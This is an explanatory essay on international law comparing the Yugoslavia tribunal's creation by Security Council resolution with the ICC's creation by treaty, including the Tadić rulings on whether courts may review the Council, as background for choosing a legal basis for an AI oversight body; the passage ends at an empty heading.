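# Security Council Resolution or Treaty: The Tadić Ruling, the International Criminal Court and the Legal Basis of an AI Oversight Body

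## How a Council resolution and a treaty each create an international body

An international body needs a legal basis, a legal act that creates it and gives it its powers. Most such bodies rest on a treaty, which states negotiate and then individually accept. A few rest on a resolution of the UN Security Council, the fifteen-state body with primary responsibility for peace and security. The Council's decisions bind all UN members. International criminal justice has an example of each. In 1993 the Council created the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) by resolution. In 1995 the tribunal's appeals judges ruled, in the case of the defendant Duško Tadić, that the Council had the power to do so. In 1998 states adopted the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the permanent International Criminal Court (ICC).

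The designers of an AI oversight body, a possible international institution with powers to inspect, evaluate or restrict the development of advanced AI, will also have to choose between a Security Council resolution and a treaty. The examples of the Yugoslavia tribunal and the International Criminal Court do not settle which to use, because inspecting a data centre is very different from trying someone for war crimes, but the same law governs the choice.

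### How the Council votes and whom it binds

The United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, gives China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States permanent seats on the Security Council. The General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, elects the other ten members for two-year terms.

Each of the Council's fifteen members has one vote. A procedural decision needs any nine votes in favour. Under Article 27 of the Charter, every other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". That phrase is the only basis for the veto, a word that does not appear in the Charter. If one permanent member votes against a substantive resolution, it fails, even with fourteen votes in favour. According to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods*, there were disagreements in the early years about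 which decisions were procedural, and in 1949 the General Assembly recommended a list of questions for the Council to treat as procedural.

A permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain, and the resolution passes if it has nine votes in favour, according to the United Nations' *Voting System*. The Council allows this even though "concurring votes", read literally, would seem to require all five permanent members to vote in favour. In 2020 the Council adopted resolution 2504 with one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining. That was only the fourth such case, by the count in *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement will sit on the Security Council in 2022*, a note on Council procedure. A sponsor can therefore succeed when permanent members abstain, but not if one votes against. Even if all five vote in favour, the sponsor still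 needs votes from four elected members, and any seven members of the Council can defeat a resolution by withholding their votes.

Under Article 27 of the Charter, a state that is party to a dispute must abstain from voting only when the Council acts under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, or under a similar provision on regional arrangements. The duty does not extend to Chapter VII, under which the Council imposes binding measures, so a permanent member may veto enforcement measures against itself.

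A vote among fifteen states binds all the other UN members because they agreed in advance to be bound. Under Article 24 of the Charter, the members give the Council primary responsibility for peace and security and accept that it acts on their behalf. In Article 25 they "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". Article 48 lets the Council choose whether all members or only some must act.

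Under Article 103 of the Charter, when a member's Charter duties conflict with its duties under any other international agreement, the Charter duties prevail. Article 25 requires members to carry out Council decisions, so a state cannot cite another treaty as a reason for refusing.

The Council's power has limits. Articles 25 and 103 give force only to its decisions, and states may ignore its recommendations. Article 24 requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles, and Article 25 ends with the words "in accordance with the present Charter". No article gives a judge the power to decide whether the Council has stayed within these limits, which became important when Tadić's lawyers challenged the court that was about to try him.

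### Chapter VII, from finding to force

The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the Charter. Before it can adopt enforcement measures, the Council must determine under Article 39 that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists, as the United Nations' guide to the Council's practice, *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, explains. The Charter defines none of these three terms, which gives the Council wide discretion, especially over what counts as a "threat to the peace".

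After the finding, the Council may make recommendations or decide on measures. Article 40 allows it to call first for provisional measures, such as a ceasefire, that leave the parties' legal claims untouched. Article 41 covers measures "not involving the use of armed force", and its examples are interrupting trade, transport and communications and breaking off diplomatic relations. The examples include neither a court nor an inspectorate, but the list opens with "these may include", and the judges in Tadić held in 1995 that the tribunal was an Article 41 measure. Article 42 permits action by air, sea or land forces if the Council considers that Article 41 measures have proved inadequate or would be, so it need not try sanctions first.

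Article 29, in Chapter V of the UN Charter, lets the Council set up whatever "subsidiary organs" it thinks it needs. A subsidiary organ is a body that a main UN organ creates by its own decision to help it carry out its work. Many of these bodies have no power over anyone. States must obey a subsidiary organ only if a binding decision requires them to, which is why the Council used Chapter VII for the ICTY.

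Chapter VII enforcement measures are also exempt from Article 2(7), which bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. Criminal trials and the licensing of laboratories are ordinarily domestic matters, so an international body will usually need either that exemption or the state's consent to carry them out inside a state.

The Charter does not require national parliaments to ratify a Council decision. States may still have to pass laws before their police can arrest anyone under the decision, but their international duty begins the day the Council imposes it.

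### How a treaty creates a body

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for treaties between states, including those that found international organisations. These rules grew out of long practice, and according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* (1999), states regard them as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally.

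Governments negotiate a treaty through representatives, who normally carry "full powers", a document that authorises them to act for their state. Adopting the text requires the consent of every participating state by default, but at an international conference two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Adoption fixes the wording but does not commit any state to join, so a government that is outvoted on a clause can stay out of the treaty.

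States then sign the treaty. If the treaty is subject to ratification, signing does not bind a state to the treaty's terms, but Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty. According to the United Nations guide, the gap between signing and ratifying gives governments time to win approval at home and pass any legislation the treaty requires. The state then deposits its instrument of ratification with a depositary, often the UN Secretary-General. A state that never signed can usually accede later, which has the same legal effect as ratification. A state that has joined in either way becomes a "state party" once the treaty takes effect for it.

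The body can exist only once the treaty enters into force, and the drafters choose the condition for that. If they choose none, every negotiating state must consent first, so any one of them can hold up the rest. Large treaties therefore tend to require a set number of ratifications, which for the Rome Statute was 60. Drafters can also require the consent of particular states. This makes sense where the body would be pointless without those states, but it puts the treaty at risk if they stall. States that join later are bound from the date they join. Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, the negotiating states can also agree to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force.

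A treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates "either obligations or rights for a third State" only with that state's consent. If the parties intend to place an obligation on a third state, that state must accept it expressly and in writing. A state that joins may try to exclude particular clauses by a reservation, but the treaty can forbid this, and a reservation to a treaty that founds an organisation normally needs acceptance by that organisation's competent organ.

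The Council can bind states that had no part in its vote because they consented to the Charter, which is itself a treaty. Under Article 110 it took effect once the five permanent members and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it, and states that joined later accepted the same obligations. Both routes therefore rest on consent, but a party to the Rome Statute agreed to a particular court with the text in front of it, while a UN member agreed to carry out decisions that the Council had yet to make, in many cases on subjects nobody had yet thought of. The main legal question about any body the Council creates is how far that general consent extends.

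### The two courts and Duško Tadić

The Council established the ICTY on 25 May 1993 to try individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide in the former Yugoslavia, while fighting continued in Croatia and Bosnia. The tribunal, which sat in The Hague, had no rules of procedure, cases or prosecutor when its first judges arrived that November, according to the ICTY's *History*. Its early defendants were mostly low- and middle-ranking men whom survivors could identify. In 1999 it became the first international court to charge a sitting head of state, the Yugoslav president Slobodan Milošević. It closed on 31 December 2017.

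The ICC is also in The Hague, but it is permanent and its work is not limited to a single war. States adopted the Rome Statute on 17 July 1998, and the ICTY's *Chronology* dates the court's establishment to 1 July 2002, after the sixtieth ratification. The states that have joined govern the court through the Assembly of States Parties, which oversees its management and makes its rules. The Assembly's Bureau moved the 2026 session from New York to The Hague because of US sanctions on elected court officials and visa restrictions on some delegations, according to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties to be held in The Hague* (2026). The court's president is among the sanctioned officials, according to Jimenez Martinez's *Governing Under Siege* (2026). The Bureau also called for the immediate revocation of sanctions on the court itself in a separate ICC statement,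 *The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties regrets sanctions against the ICC*.

Duško Tadić was a minor figure in the Bosnian war. He came from Kozarac, a town in the north-west, where he was president of the local board of the Serb Democratic Party, according to the ICTY's *Case Information Sheet “Prijedor” (IT-94-1) Duško Tadić*. The attack on Kozarac that began on 24 May 1992 killed some 800 civilians out of a population of around 4,000. Bosnian Serb forces drove out the remaining non-Serbs and confined thousands of Muslims and Croats from the wider area in the Omarska, Keraterm and Trnopolje camps. The prosecution accused Tadić of taking part in the attacks and in murder and maltreatment inside and outside the camps. It charged him with crimes against humanity, grave breaches of the 1949 Geneva Conventions (the treaties that protect people in wartime) and violations of the laws or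 customs of war.

German police arrested Tadić in Munich in February 1994 (the tribunal's documents give both the 12th and the 13th). Germany intended to try him, according to *German Government Arrests Serb for War Crimes* (1994), a legal news report, but the ICTY's prosecutor insisted that the tribunal had primacy over national courts. The proceedings to take over the case ran from 11 October to 8 November 1994, according to the ICTY's archive record, *Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić (IT-94-1)*. Germany handed him over to the tribunal in The Hague on 24 April 1995, and he pleaded not guilty two days later. His lawyers argued that the Security Council had no power to create the tribunal. The appeals judges rejected that argument on 2 October 1995, seven months before the trial began.

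Tadić's trial opened on 7 May 1996 and took 79 days, with 126 witnesses. A year after it opened, the judges convicted him on eleven counts, and in July 1997 they sentenced him to 20 years. The appeals judges added nine more convictions in 1999 (ICTY, *Dusko Tadic transferred to Germany to serve Prison Sentence*, 2000). His sentence rose to 25 years that November and fell back to 20 on appeal in January 2000. He served it in Germany and was released early on 17 July 2008, after more than fourteen years in custody.

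### Four questions for a chooser

Anyone choosing a legal basis for a new body needs to answer four questions, the first of which is whether the body would be legal. If a resolution creates it, the doubt is whether the Charter allows the Council to create such a body, and who may rule on that. If a treaty creates it, its member states have consented to it, so doubts arise mostly where it claims power over people from states that did not join.

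The two methods also differ in which states must cooperate and whom the body can investigate or restrain. A resolution can legally bind every UN member at once, while a treaty binds only its parties. However, the ICTY did not always obtain its suspects, even when states had a legal duty to cooperate.

The Security Council can create a body in an afternoon if nine members vote for it and no permanent member vetoes it, while a treaty body has to wait until enough states ratify the treaty. Either kind of body then needs funding every year.

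The last question is how durable the body is, which depends on who can end it or deprive it of resources, and on whether a state that comes to oppose it can leave.

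## Why the Yugoslavia tribunal was founded by resolution and the ICC by treaty

The Council's members could have tried to create the Yugoslavia tribunal by treaty, and two of them said on the night of the vote that they would have preferred to. In November 1992 the General Assembly had already asked the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, to draft a statute for a permanent court. Governments were therefore considering both courts at about the same time, and they gave each a different legal basis.

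### Five resolutions in ten months

The Council moved towards a tribunal in steps, which Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali later traced in his *Report of the Secretary-General Pursuant to Paragraph 2 of Security Council Resolution 808* (S/25704). In resolution 764, of 13 July 1992, the Council reaffirmed that anyone who commits or orders grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions is individually responsible for them. A month later, in resolution 771, it asked states and humanitarian organisations to hand over what they knew about violations and, acting under Chapter VII, required all parties to comply with its demands or face further measures. In resolution 780, of 6 October, it asked Boutros-Ghali to set up a commission of experts to examine the evidence.

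The commission's five members concluded in an interim report, which reached the Council in February 1993, that mass killings, torture, rape and "ethnic cleansing" had taken place. They added that a decision to create an ad hoc tribunal, one set up for a particular situation, would be consistent with the direction of their work.

On 22 February 1993 the Council adopted *Security Council resolution 808 (1993)*, by 15 votes to none according to the United Nations (1993) voting record. The Council determined that the situation was a threat to international peace and security, the finding Article 39 requires. It decided that there would be a tribunal and asked Boutros-Ghali to propose, within 60 days if possible, how to set it up. The resolution did not name a legal basis, so a treaty was still possible.

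The Council passed *Security Council resolution 827 (1993)* on 25 May. Acting expressly under Chapter VII, it established the tribunal and adopted the statute that Boutros-Ghali had drafted. It limited the tribunal's jurisdiction to serious violations of humanitarian law in the former Yugoslavia between 1 January 1991 and a date the Council would choose once peace returned. It ordered all states to cooperate with the tribunal and to change their domestic law where necessary.

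Two years later, the trial judges who first heard Tadić's challenge cited this sequence as evidence that the Council had not acted arbitrarily. Their ruling, the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion on Jurisdiction* (1995), borrowed the lawyer James O'Brien's description of four steps: condemnation, publication, investigation and punishment. By the time the Council voted on a court, it had affirmed that individuals were responsible and had heard from outside experts that the crimes were real.

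### Why Boutros-Ghali advised against a treaty

Boutros-Ghali wrote in the United Nations report that states would normally create an international tribunal by treaty. He saw two advantages in a treaty. Negotiators could examine every issue in detail, and each state could decide for itself whether to join.

He objected that a treaty would take time to negotiate and ratify, and that even then nobody could guarantee that the states whose membership mattered most would ratify it. He did not name them, but the tribunal would need suspects, witnesses and documents from Serbia, Croatia and Bosnia. A government whose own commanders were likely defendants had an obvious reason to stay out. The second objection is more serious because negotiators can sometimes finish a treaty quickly, but they cannot bind a government that refuses to join.

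A Chapter VII decision would avoid both problems, because it would take effect at once and every state would have to carry it out. Boutros-Ghali argued that there was precedent, because the Council had already created subsidiary organs under Chapter VII. He cited resolution 687 of 1991, on Iraq and Kuwait, which had led to a weapons inspectorate and a commission to compensate victims of Iraq's invasion. The Yugoslavia tribunal would also be a subsidiary organ, but a judicial one.

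As a compromise, some governments had suggested that the General Assembly, as the UN's most representative organ, help draft or review the statute. Boutros-Ghali replied that this was incompatible with the urgency the Council had expressed, and that there were other ways to involve the Assembly. The statute gave the Assembly a role in selecting judges, and the Assembly also controlled the budget.

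His case against the Assembly is weaker than his case against a treaty. The Assembly can debate a text in weeks, and its review would not have depended on national parliaments. The tribunal's first trial opened three years after the resolution, so a short review would probably have done little harm. But the review might not have stayed short once every UN member could propose amendments. Spain's delegate similarly warned that a prolonged debate on the statute within the Council could have compromised the prompt action that peace required.

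Boutros-Ghali also limited his proposal in ways that made the resolution easier to accept. The judges would decide cases independently of the Council. How long the tribunal lasted would depend on the restoration of peace in the region. It would apply only rules that were "beyond any doubt part of customary law", so that it would not matter which states had joined which conventions, and the Council could not be accused of making new criminal law. He stressed that the Council's decision was separate from the question of a permanent court, which he left to the International Law Commission and the General Assembly.

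### What Council members said at the vote

The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Three Thousand Two Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting* (1993) shows that the Council met at 9.25 p.m. on 25 May 1993. France, New Zealand, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States had sponsored the draft resolution. All fifteen members voted in favour, then made their speeches, and they were finished by 10.50 p.m.

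China's delegate, Li Zhaoxing, said that China had voted in favour because of the particular circumstances in Yugoslavia and the urgency of restoring peace, and that its vote did not mean it approved of the legal method. China's consistent position was that states should create international tribunals by treaty. Li argued that a treaty would give the tribunal a solid legal foundation and help it to work. He said the statute was already a treaty in substance, since it dealt with complicated legal and financial questions, and should take effect only after states had negotiated it and their legislatures had ratified it. The tribunal would also take priority over national courts, and Li considered it contrary to states' judicial sovereignty to impose this by resolution. He warned against setting a precedent for the abuse of Chapter VII.

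Brazil voted for the tribunal despite finding serious legal difficulties in the proposal. Its delegate, Ronaldo Sardenberg, said that many of these had not been resolved to Brazil's satisfaction, and that in ordinary circumstances they could have prevented it from supporting the tribunal. Brazil would have preferred a convention, and it thought that the General Assembly should have considered the matter too. Sardenberg described the vote as a political expression of Brazil's condemnation of the crimes. He said that the unresolved questions about the Council's powers should not hinder the tribunal's work, but that they limited what anyone could conclude from the resolution about those powers.

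Even the supporters presented the tribunal as an exception. The British delegate, David Hannay, called it "an exceptional step needed to deal with exceptional circumstances". Japan's delegate conceded that there could have been more extensive legal studies, but denied that the measures lay outside the Council's jurisdiction. Venezuela's delegate, Diego Arria, said that his government could accept parts of the statute that it might otherwise have wanted to improve because the action was exceptional.

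Other delegates valued the resolution for its binding force. France's delegate said all states now had to cooperate fully, even if this meant amending their own laws. Madeleine Albright, for the United States, said every government, including those in the former Yugoslavia, would have to hand over anyone the tribunal indicted. Spain's delegate thought the tribunal could not be effective unless states had a duty under Chapter VII to cooperate with it.

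Council members adopted Boutros-Ghali's statute without amending it, but several interpreted it differently in their speeches. Russia's delegate said that a state asked to hand over a case from its courts to the tribunal had to consider the request very seriously but could refuse if it gave reasons. Hannay thought that the tribunal's primacy over national courts related mainly to courts in the former Yugoslavia and would apply elsewhere only in exceptional circumstances. The French delegate said that the tribunal could assert its primacy at any stage, including the investigation, in the situations the statute listed. In a treaty negotiation these governments would have had to agree on a wording or recognize that they could not, but the Council left the disagreement to the judges.

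China and Brazil had insisted that the resolution should not set a precedent, but in 1994 the Council used the same method to create a tribunal for Rwanda.

### The International Law Commission's options

UN bodies had considered the idea of a permanent court on and off for half a century. Trinidad and Tobago revived it in 1989, and in November 1992 the General Assembly asked the International Law Commission to draft a statute. In July 1994 the Commission adopted the 60-article *Draft Statute for an International Criminal Court with commentaries* (1994). The Commission's members had Boutros-Ghali's report on the Yugoslavia tribunal and studied the tribunal's statute carefully, but they disagreed about whether a permanent court should have a similar legal basis.

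Some members wanted to create the court by resolutions of the Security Council and the General Assembly. They argued that resolutions would express the will of the whole international community, would be more flexible than a treaty and would bring the court into the UN without amending the Charter. They also saw a serious weakness in a treaty, because the states where terrible crimes took place might well be the least likely to join. The members would then be a circle of "virtuous" states among whom the court would never have a case. Boutros-Ghali had made much the same objection to a treaty for Yugoslavia.

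Other members wanted to amend the Charter to make the court an organ of the UN, perhaps on the same level as the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. This would have tied the court to the UN as a whole and funded it from the regular UN budget. But the UN had never added a principal organ. Under Article 108 of the Charter, two-thirds of the members must ratify an amendment, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so any one of the five could have blocked the court by not ratifying.

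The Commission chose to found the court by treaty and link it to the UN through a separate agreement. It modeled that agreement on the one between the UN and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities and was also founded by its own treaty.

The Commission argued that a resolution would not work without a treaty, for three reasons. First, General Assembly resolutions do not bind states in their conduct outside the UN, so the Assembly could not oblige a state to hand over a suspect. Second, a treaty that a state has accepted under its own constitution normally has the force of law in that state, and police and courts there may need that legal force before they can act against an individual. Third, a UN organ can easily amend or revoke its own resolutions, which makes them a poor basis for a permanent court.

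The first of these reasons applies only to the Assembly. The Security Council had imposed exactly this obligation on every state in resolution 827, fourteen months earlier, and the Commission did not explain why it could not do so again. A fairly obvious explanation is that Chapter VII measures depend on an Article 39 finding. A permanent court would deal with crimes that nobody had yet committed, in countries that nobody could yet name, and it is hard to see what finding the Council could have made in advance. The Commission's members disagreed about how far the Council's Chapter VII powers went, and they recorded that they were taking no position.

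### How much control the Council would have

A treaty court can still depend on the Security Council if the treaty gives the Council a role, and the Commission's draft gave it a large one. Article 23 let the Council refer situations to the court, including those in states that had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. The Commission intended this power to spare the Council from creating a new tribunal for each emergency, and it also partly answered the objection about "virtuous" states. No one could bring a case about aggression until the Council had found that a state had committed it. The draft also barred any prosecution arising from a situation that the Council was dealing with under Chapter VII, unless the Council decided otherwise.

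Because of this last rule, a permanent member could have used its veto to protect suspects. If the Council had imposed sanctions over a civil war, for example, the court's prosecutor could not have charged anyone for crimes in that war without the Council's permission, which a single permanent member could have blocked. The Commission replied that the rule was not a simple veto, because it applied only while the Council was taking action under Chapter VII. Prosecutions could have begun once that action ended, but some Chapter VII measures last for years.

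Several of the Commission's members objected that political decisions made elsewhere should not stop the court from working. Another objection was that Article 23 would treat states unequally, favouring Council members over other states and permanent members most of all. This was likely to discourage states from joining, and the court could exist only if enough of them did.

The ad hoc tribunals covered only particular conflicts, which gave governments another reason to want a court that could act without the Council. At the vote on resolution 827, Arria listed people no court had tried, including the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia and the warlords in Somalia. Kofi Annan, by then Secretary-General, made the same criticism after the Rome Conference in a speech published by the United Nations (1998). He said that setting up courts for particular conflicts seemed to imply that the same crimes would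 go unpunished at other times and places. A court that needed the Council's approval for every case would have had the same defect, because a permanent member could have vetoed any case against its own officials or those of its allies.

The permanent members wanted to keep more control, and they began the negotiations broadly in favour of the Commission's rule on situations before the Council. In 1997 Singapore proposed reversing the rule so that a case would go ahead unless the Council voted to suspend it, and Britain came to support this. Because of the veto, the change meant that a single permanent member could no longer keep a case blocked, but could prevent the Council from blocking one. The Rome Statute contains a version of Singapore's rule.

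These arguments took place in a series of UN committees open to all member states. An Ad Hoc Committee under Adriaan Bos of the Netherlands met in New York in April and August 1995 to review the Commission's draft, and it recommended a diplomatic conference, according to *Work continues on International Criminal Court*, a news item of the time. A Preparatory Committee then spent two years on a negotiating text. In December 1996 the General Assembly decided to hold the conference in 1998, and a year later it accepted Italy's offer to host it, according to the conference's Final Act. By then the legal basis was no longer in dispute. A week before the conference opened, the United Nations' *Historic Meeting Seeks To Create Global Jurisdiction To Try Individuals* (1998) described the conference's task as creating a court by treaty among states.

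### The bargain and the vote in Rome

The conference ran from 15 June to 17 July 1998. The United States argued most forcefully for a more limited court. On 9 July its chief delegate, David Scheffer, warned that his government would "actively oppose this Court" unless its position on jurisdiction prevailed, according to Human Rights Watch (1998), which was campaigning for a stronger court. Scheffer insisted that the court be able to investigate a person only if that person's own government had ratified the treaty, and he opposed an independent prosecutor. The US government also wanted the Security Council to determine whether aggression had occurred, according to *International Criminal Court, Rome Statute*, an American summary of its policy.

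Together these demands would have let the United States decide whether the court could ever try an American. By staying out of the treaty, it could have kept its nationals outside the court's jurisdiction, even for crimes committed in a member state. Without an independent prosecutor, only governments or the Security Council could have referred cases, and the United States has a veto in the Council.

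Most delegations did not accept this. They let the prosecutor open investigations with judges' approval, and they let the court try crimes committed on the territory of a state party even when the suspect came from a state outside the treaty. To get a text that most governments could support, they also left some issues unresolved, including aggression, which they listed among the court's crimes but which the court could not try until states agreed on a definition. The Council could still refer situations to the court or suspend its cases for a time.

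The conference adopted the statute on 17 July by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Statute of Court Adopted by Non-Recorded Vote of 120 in Favour* (1998). *Permanent International Criminal Court established*, a news item from that summer, reported that the United States had asked for the vote. Nobody recorded how each state voted, so the names of the seven come from other accounts. Human Rights Watch's *Stop Threatening International Court, US Officials Told* (1998) and the American Society of International Law's *Results of the Rome Conference for an International Criminal Court* both list China, Iraq, Israel, Libya, Qatar, the United States and Yemen. Nearly all US allies voted in favour.

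Scheffer told a Senate committee later that month that the outcome had consequences that "do not serve the cause of international justice", and he hoped states would correct the treaty's flaws. Israel objected to a clause that made it a war crime for an occupying power to move its own civilians into occupied territory, and saw the clause as aimed at its settlements. China objected to the court's power over nationals of states outside the treaty and to the prosecutor's independence. China had argued for a treaty in 1993 and now voted against one, but in both years it held that an international court should not have power over a state that had not ratified its statute.

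Some governments thought the court was too weak, or too weak in particular areas. India, which withheld its support, had proposed adding nuclear weapons to the list of weapons whose use the statute would punish, but the conference rejected the amendment. India's delegate complained that the statute banned no weapon of mass destruction (Acronym Institute, 1998).

### The conditions behind each choice

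In 1993 the Security Council was responding to one war, so it could identify a threat to the peace, limit the tribunal to the territory where the threat existed, and promise to close it after peace returned. Most Council members thought these limits brought the tribunal within Chapter VII, and the limits also persuaded doubters such as China and Brazil to vote for it. The founders of the ICC wanted a court for crimes committed at any time after it began work, and they had no single emergency to point to. They also wanted the court to be permanent, and the Council could have abolished a court it had created by resolution.

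The states involved also differed in their willingness to consent. The Yugoslavia tribunal had to obtain suspects and evidence from governments that were unlikely to ratify a treaty, so its founders needed a method that did not depend on those governments' consent. The ICC's founders had 120 states willing to vote for its statute, enough to make a treaty worthwhile even if some important states stayed outside. As members of the International Law Commission had predicted, using a treaty left a gap, because a government that expects its own officials to be charged can decline to join. The Security Council can partly fill that gap by referring situations to the court, but only when no permanent member vetoes the referral.

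The permanent members' attitude mattered as much as either of these conditions. All five voted for a tribunal confined to the former Yugoslavia, where few of their own nationals were likely to become defendants. The United States and China voted against the ICC, which might try their own officials. Either vote would have been a veto in the Security Council, but at the Rome conference they were two votes out of 127, and the statute passed.

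## Who may rule on whether the Council acted lawfully

On 23 June 1995, Tadić's lawyers asked the tribunal to dismiss every charge. They argued, among other things, that the Council had no power to create a criminal court, echoing doubts like those of China and Brazil. The judges, who owed their positions to the Council, first had to decide whether they were allowed to consider that argument.

The tribunal's trial judges and appeals judges gave opposite answers within eight weeks of each other, and later courts have not settled the matter.

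### The trial judges' refusal

On 10 August 1995, three trial judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that nothing in its statute let them examine whether the Council had acted lawfully in creating it. They accepted that a defendant could dispute whether the alleged crimes fell within the period, territory and offences that the statute covered, because those were questions of jurisdiction, but they considered the lawfulness of the tribunal's creation a different matter. In their view, the tribunal was "not a constitutional court", and the Council had given it power only to try people for war crimes.

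Tadić's lawyers had referred to three cases from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), and the trial judges thought all three counted against his argument. In the *Expenses* opinion of 1962, the ICJ observed that the UN has no procedure for testing whether its organs' acts are valid, and that the Charter's drafters had rejected proposals to give the ICJ that role. In the *Namibia* opinion of 1971, on South Africa's continued presence there, it said it had no power of judicial review over UN organs. The third case arose from the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, after which the Council required Libya to surrender two suspects. In that case, Judge Weeramantry of the ICJ wrote in 1992 that the Council alone decides whether a threat to the peace exists.

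The trial judges also considered the question political. They had no legal standard for weighing the facts and policy that determined whether the war threatened international peace and whether a tribunal would help to restore it. They accepted that the Council's power had limits. The Charter is a treaty that delegates certain powers, so the Council would exceed them if it acted arbitrarily or for an ulterior purpose. But they did not think this meant that a court could enforce those limits.

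The defence illustrated this point with an absurd example, a tribunal for punishing people with white hair. The judges replied that the Council had confined the tribunal to well-established crimes. That was true, but it did not settle who could stop the Council if it ever created a tribunal like the one in the example.

The trial judges said that they could not review the Council's decision, but they still considered most of the defence's arguments and rejected them, because they thought it important that people should see a criminal court as legitimate.

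### The appeals judges' reversal

Under the tribunal's rules, Tadić could appeal before trial only if the judges had dismissed an objection to their jurisdiction. The prosecution argued that he could not appeal, because the lawfulness of the tribunal's creation was not a matter of jurisdiction. The five appeals judges disagreed in the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995). They reasoned that if Tadić had to wait, he might go through a long and expensive trial only to learn that the tribunal had no right to hold it.

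The appeals judges then rejected the trial judges' reasoning, beginning with the meaning of "jurisdiction". The trial judges had used the word for the limits on which people, places, dates and crimes a court may deal with. The appeals judges defined it as a lawful power to state the law with authority and finality, and said those limits only show where a court may use that power. If the Council had not validly created the tribunal, the tribunal would have no such power over anyone, so an objection to its creation was the most basic objection to jurisdiction that a defendant could make. They added that a narrower definition might suit a national legal system, because another court can take up whatever the first one cannot. International law has no such arrangement, so each tribunal has to settle these questions for itself.

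The appeals judges next considered Kompetenz-Kompetenz, a court's inherent authority to rule on whether it may hear a case. The trial judges had found no sign that the Council intended the tribunal to examine its own creation. The appeals judges instead looked for a sign that the Council had taken this authority away. They held that it comes with being a court and that only an express clause can limit it, if even that can. Because the statute did not mention the subject, the chambers' different starting assumptions led them to different results.

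The appeals judges cited *Effect of Awards*, a 1954 ICJ opinion, in support. The General Assembly had created a tribunal for disputes between the UN and its staff, and the ICJ had to consider an argument that a subordinate body's rulings could not bind the Assembly. The ICJ answered that this depended on what the Assembly had meant to create and what functions it had assigned, and concluded that the Assembly had meant to create a judicial body. The appeals judges applied the same test to the Council. The Council could create only subsidiary organs, but it had chosen to make this one a court, and a court has some powers even if its founder does not list them.

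The precedent does not fit perfectly, because the staff tribunal's statute expressly let it settle disputes about its own competence, as the ICJ's does, while the ICTY's had no such clause. The appeals judges treated these clauses as written confirmation of a power that courts have anyway. They could cite the ICJ's 1953 *Nottebohm* ruling, in which the ICJ said that general international law accepts that arbitrators may decide their own jurisdiction, and that this principle has particular force for a standing court.

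The appeals judges agreed with the trial judges that the tribunal could not supervise the Council. Its primary jurisdiction was to try people for war crimes. But they held that it also had incidental jurisdiction, meaning authority over questions it had to answer to do that job, and could examine resolution 827 for this purpose alone. On this reading, the *Namibia* opinion helped Tadić. The ICJ had denied that it had a power of review, but it then immediately considered objections to the resolutions before it, because it could not otherwise determine the resolutions' legal consequences. In 1954, too, it had checked whether the Charter allowed the Assembly to create the staff tribunal.

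The appeals judges quickly dismissed the political-question argument. The ICJ had consistently rejected it, on the ground that interpreting a treaty is a job for judges even when the dispute has political causes. The question was also easier to treat as a legal one because, by the time of the appeal, Tadić's lawyers no longer denied that the war threatened the peace. They disputed only whether the Charter allowed the Council to respond by creating a court, which depended on the meaning of a few articles.

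The judges claimed only a small power of review. They wrote that the more discretion the Charter gives the Council, the less room a tribunal has to review its actions, but that some room remains, particularly where the Council has plainly contradicted the Charter's purposes and principles. They decided by four votes to one that they could examine Tadić's challenge, then unanimously dismissed it.

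### Judges Li and Sidhwa

Judge Haopei Li cast the vote against. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Li on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal*, Li (1995) argued that the power to decide jurisdiction let the judges determine the tribunal's own jurisdiction, but not the competence of the Council that had created it. In his view, neither the statute nor the Charter authorised them to review a Council resolution, so their review was "ultra vires and unlawful", that is, beyond their legal powers. He also thought judges unqualified for the task because they had trained only in law and were "really ignorant" of the political matters involved in deciding what threatens peace and how to respond.

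Li's point about ignorance is strong against a judge second-guessing an Article 39 finding. It is weaker against Tadić's remaining question, whether the wording of Article 41 can cover a court, because a judge does not need diplomatic experience to answer that. Li's point about authority is harder to answer, because the statute neither granted nor removed the power to rule on whether the Council acted lawfully. The majority thought a court has that power unless someone removes it, while Li thought someone must first grant it.

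Judge Sidhwa voted with the majority but for his own reasons. *Separate Opinion of Judge Sidhwa on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal* (Sidhwa, 1995) starts closer to Li's position. Sidhwa read the Charter as placing no principal organ above another and giving none of them a power to review the rest. He also noted that American law does not let individuals attack a court's establishment in their own cases. But he thought the ICJ had found a way to examine other organs' acts without claiming a power to review them. He quoted several of its judges in the *Namibia* case, who had said that a court cannot work out the consequences of an act without first checking that the act is lawful. Sidhwa thought the tribunal had a further reason to check, because its defendants, unlike states before the ICJ, do not appear by consent.

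Sidhwa also asked what would happen if the tribunal found a serious flaw in its own creation. It might declare the flaw and leave the Council to correct it, or declare the flaw and continue as a temporary court until the Council acted. He left the choice open. The second option is hard to reconcile with the majority's reasoning, under which an invalidly created tribunal has no power over anyone, including the people it is detaining.

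### Judges with an interest in the answer

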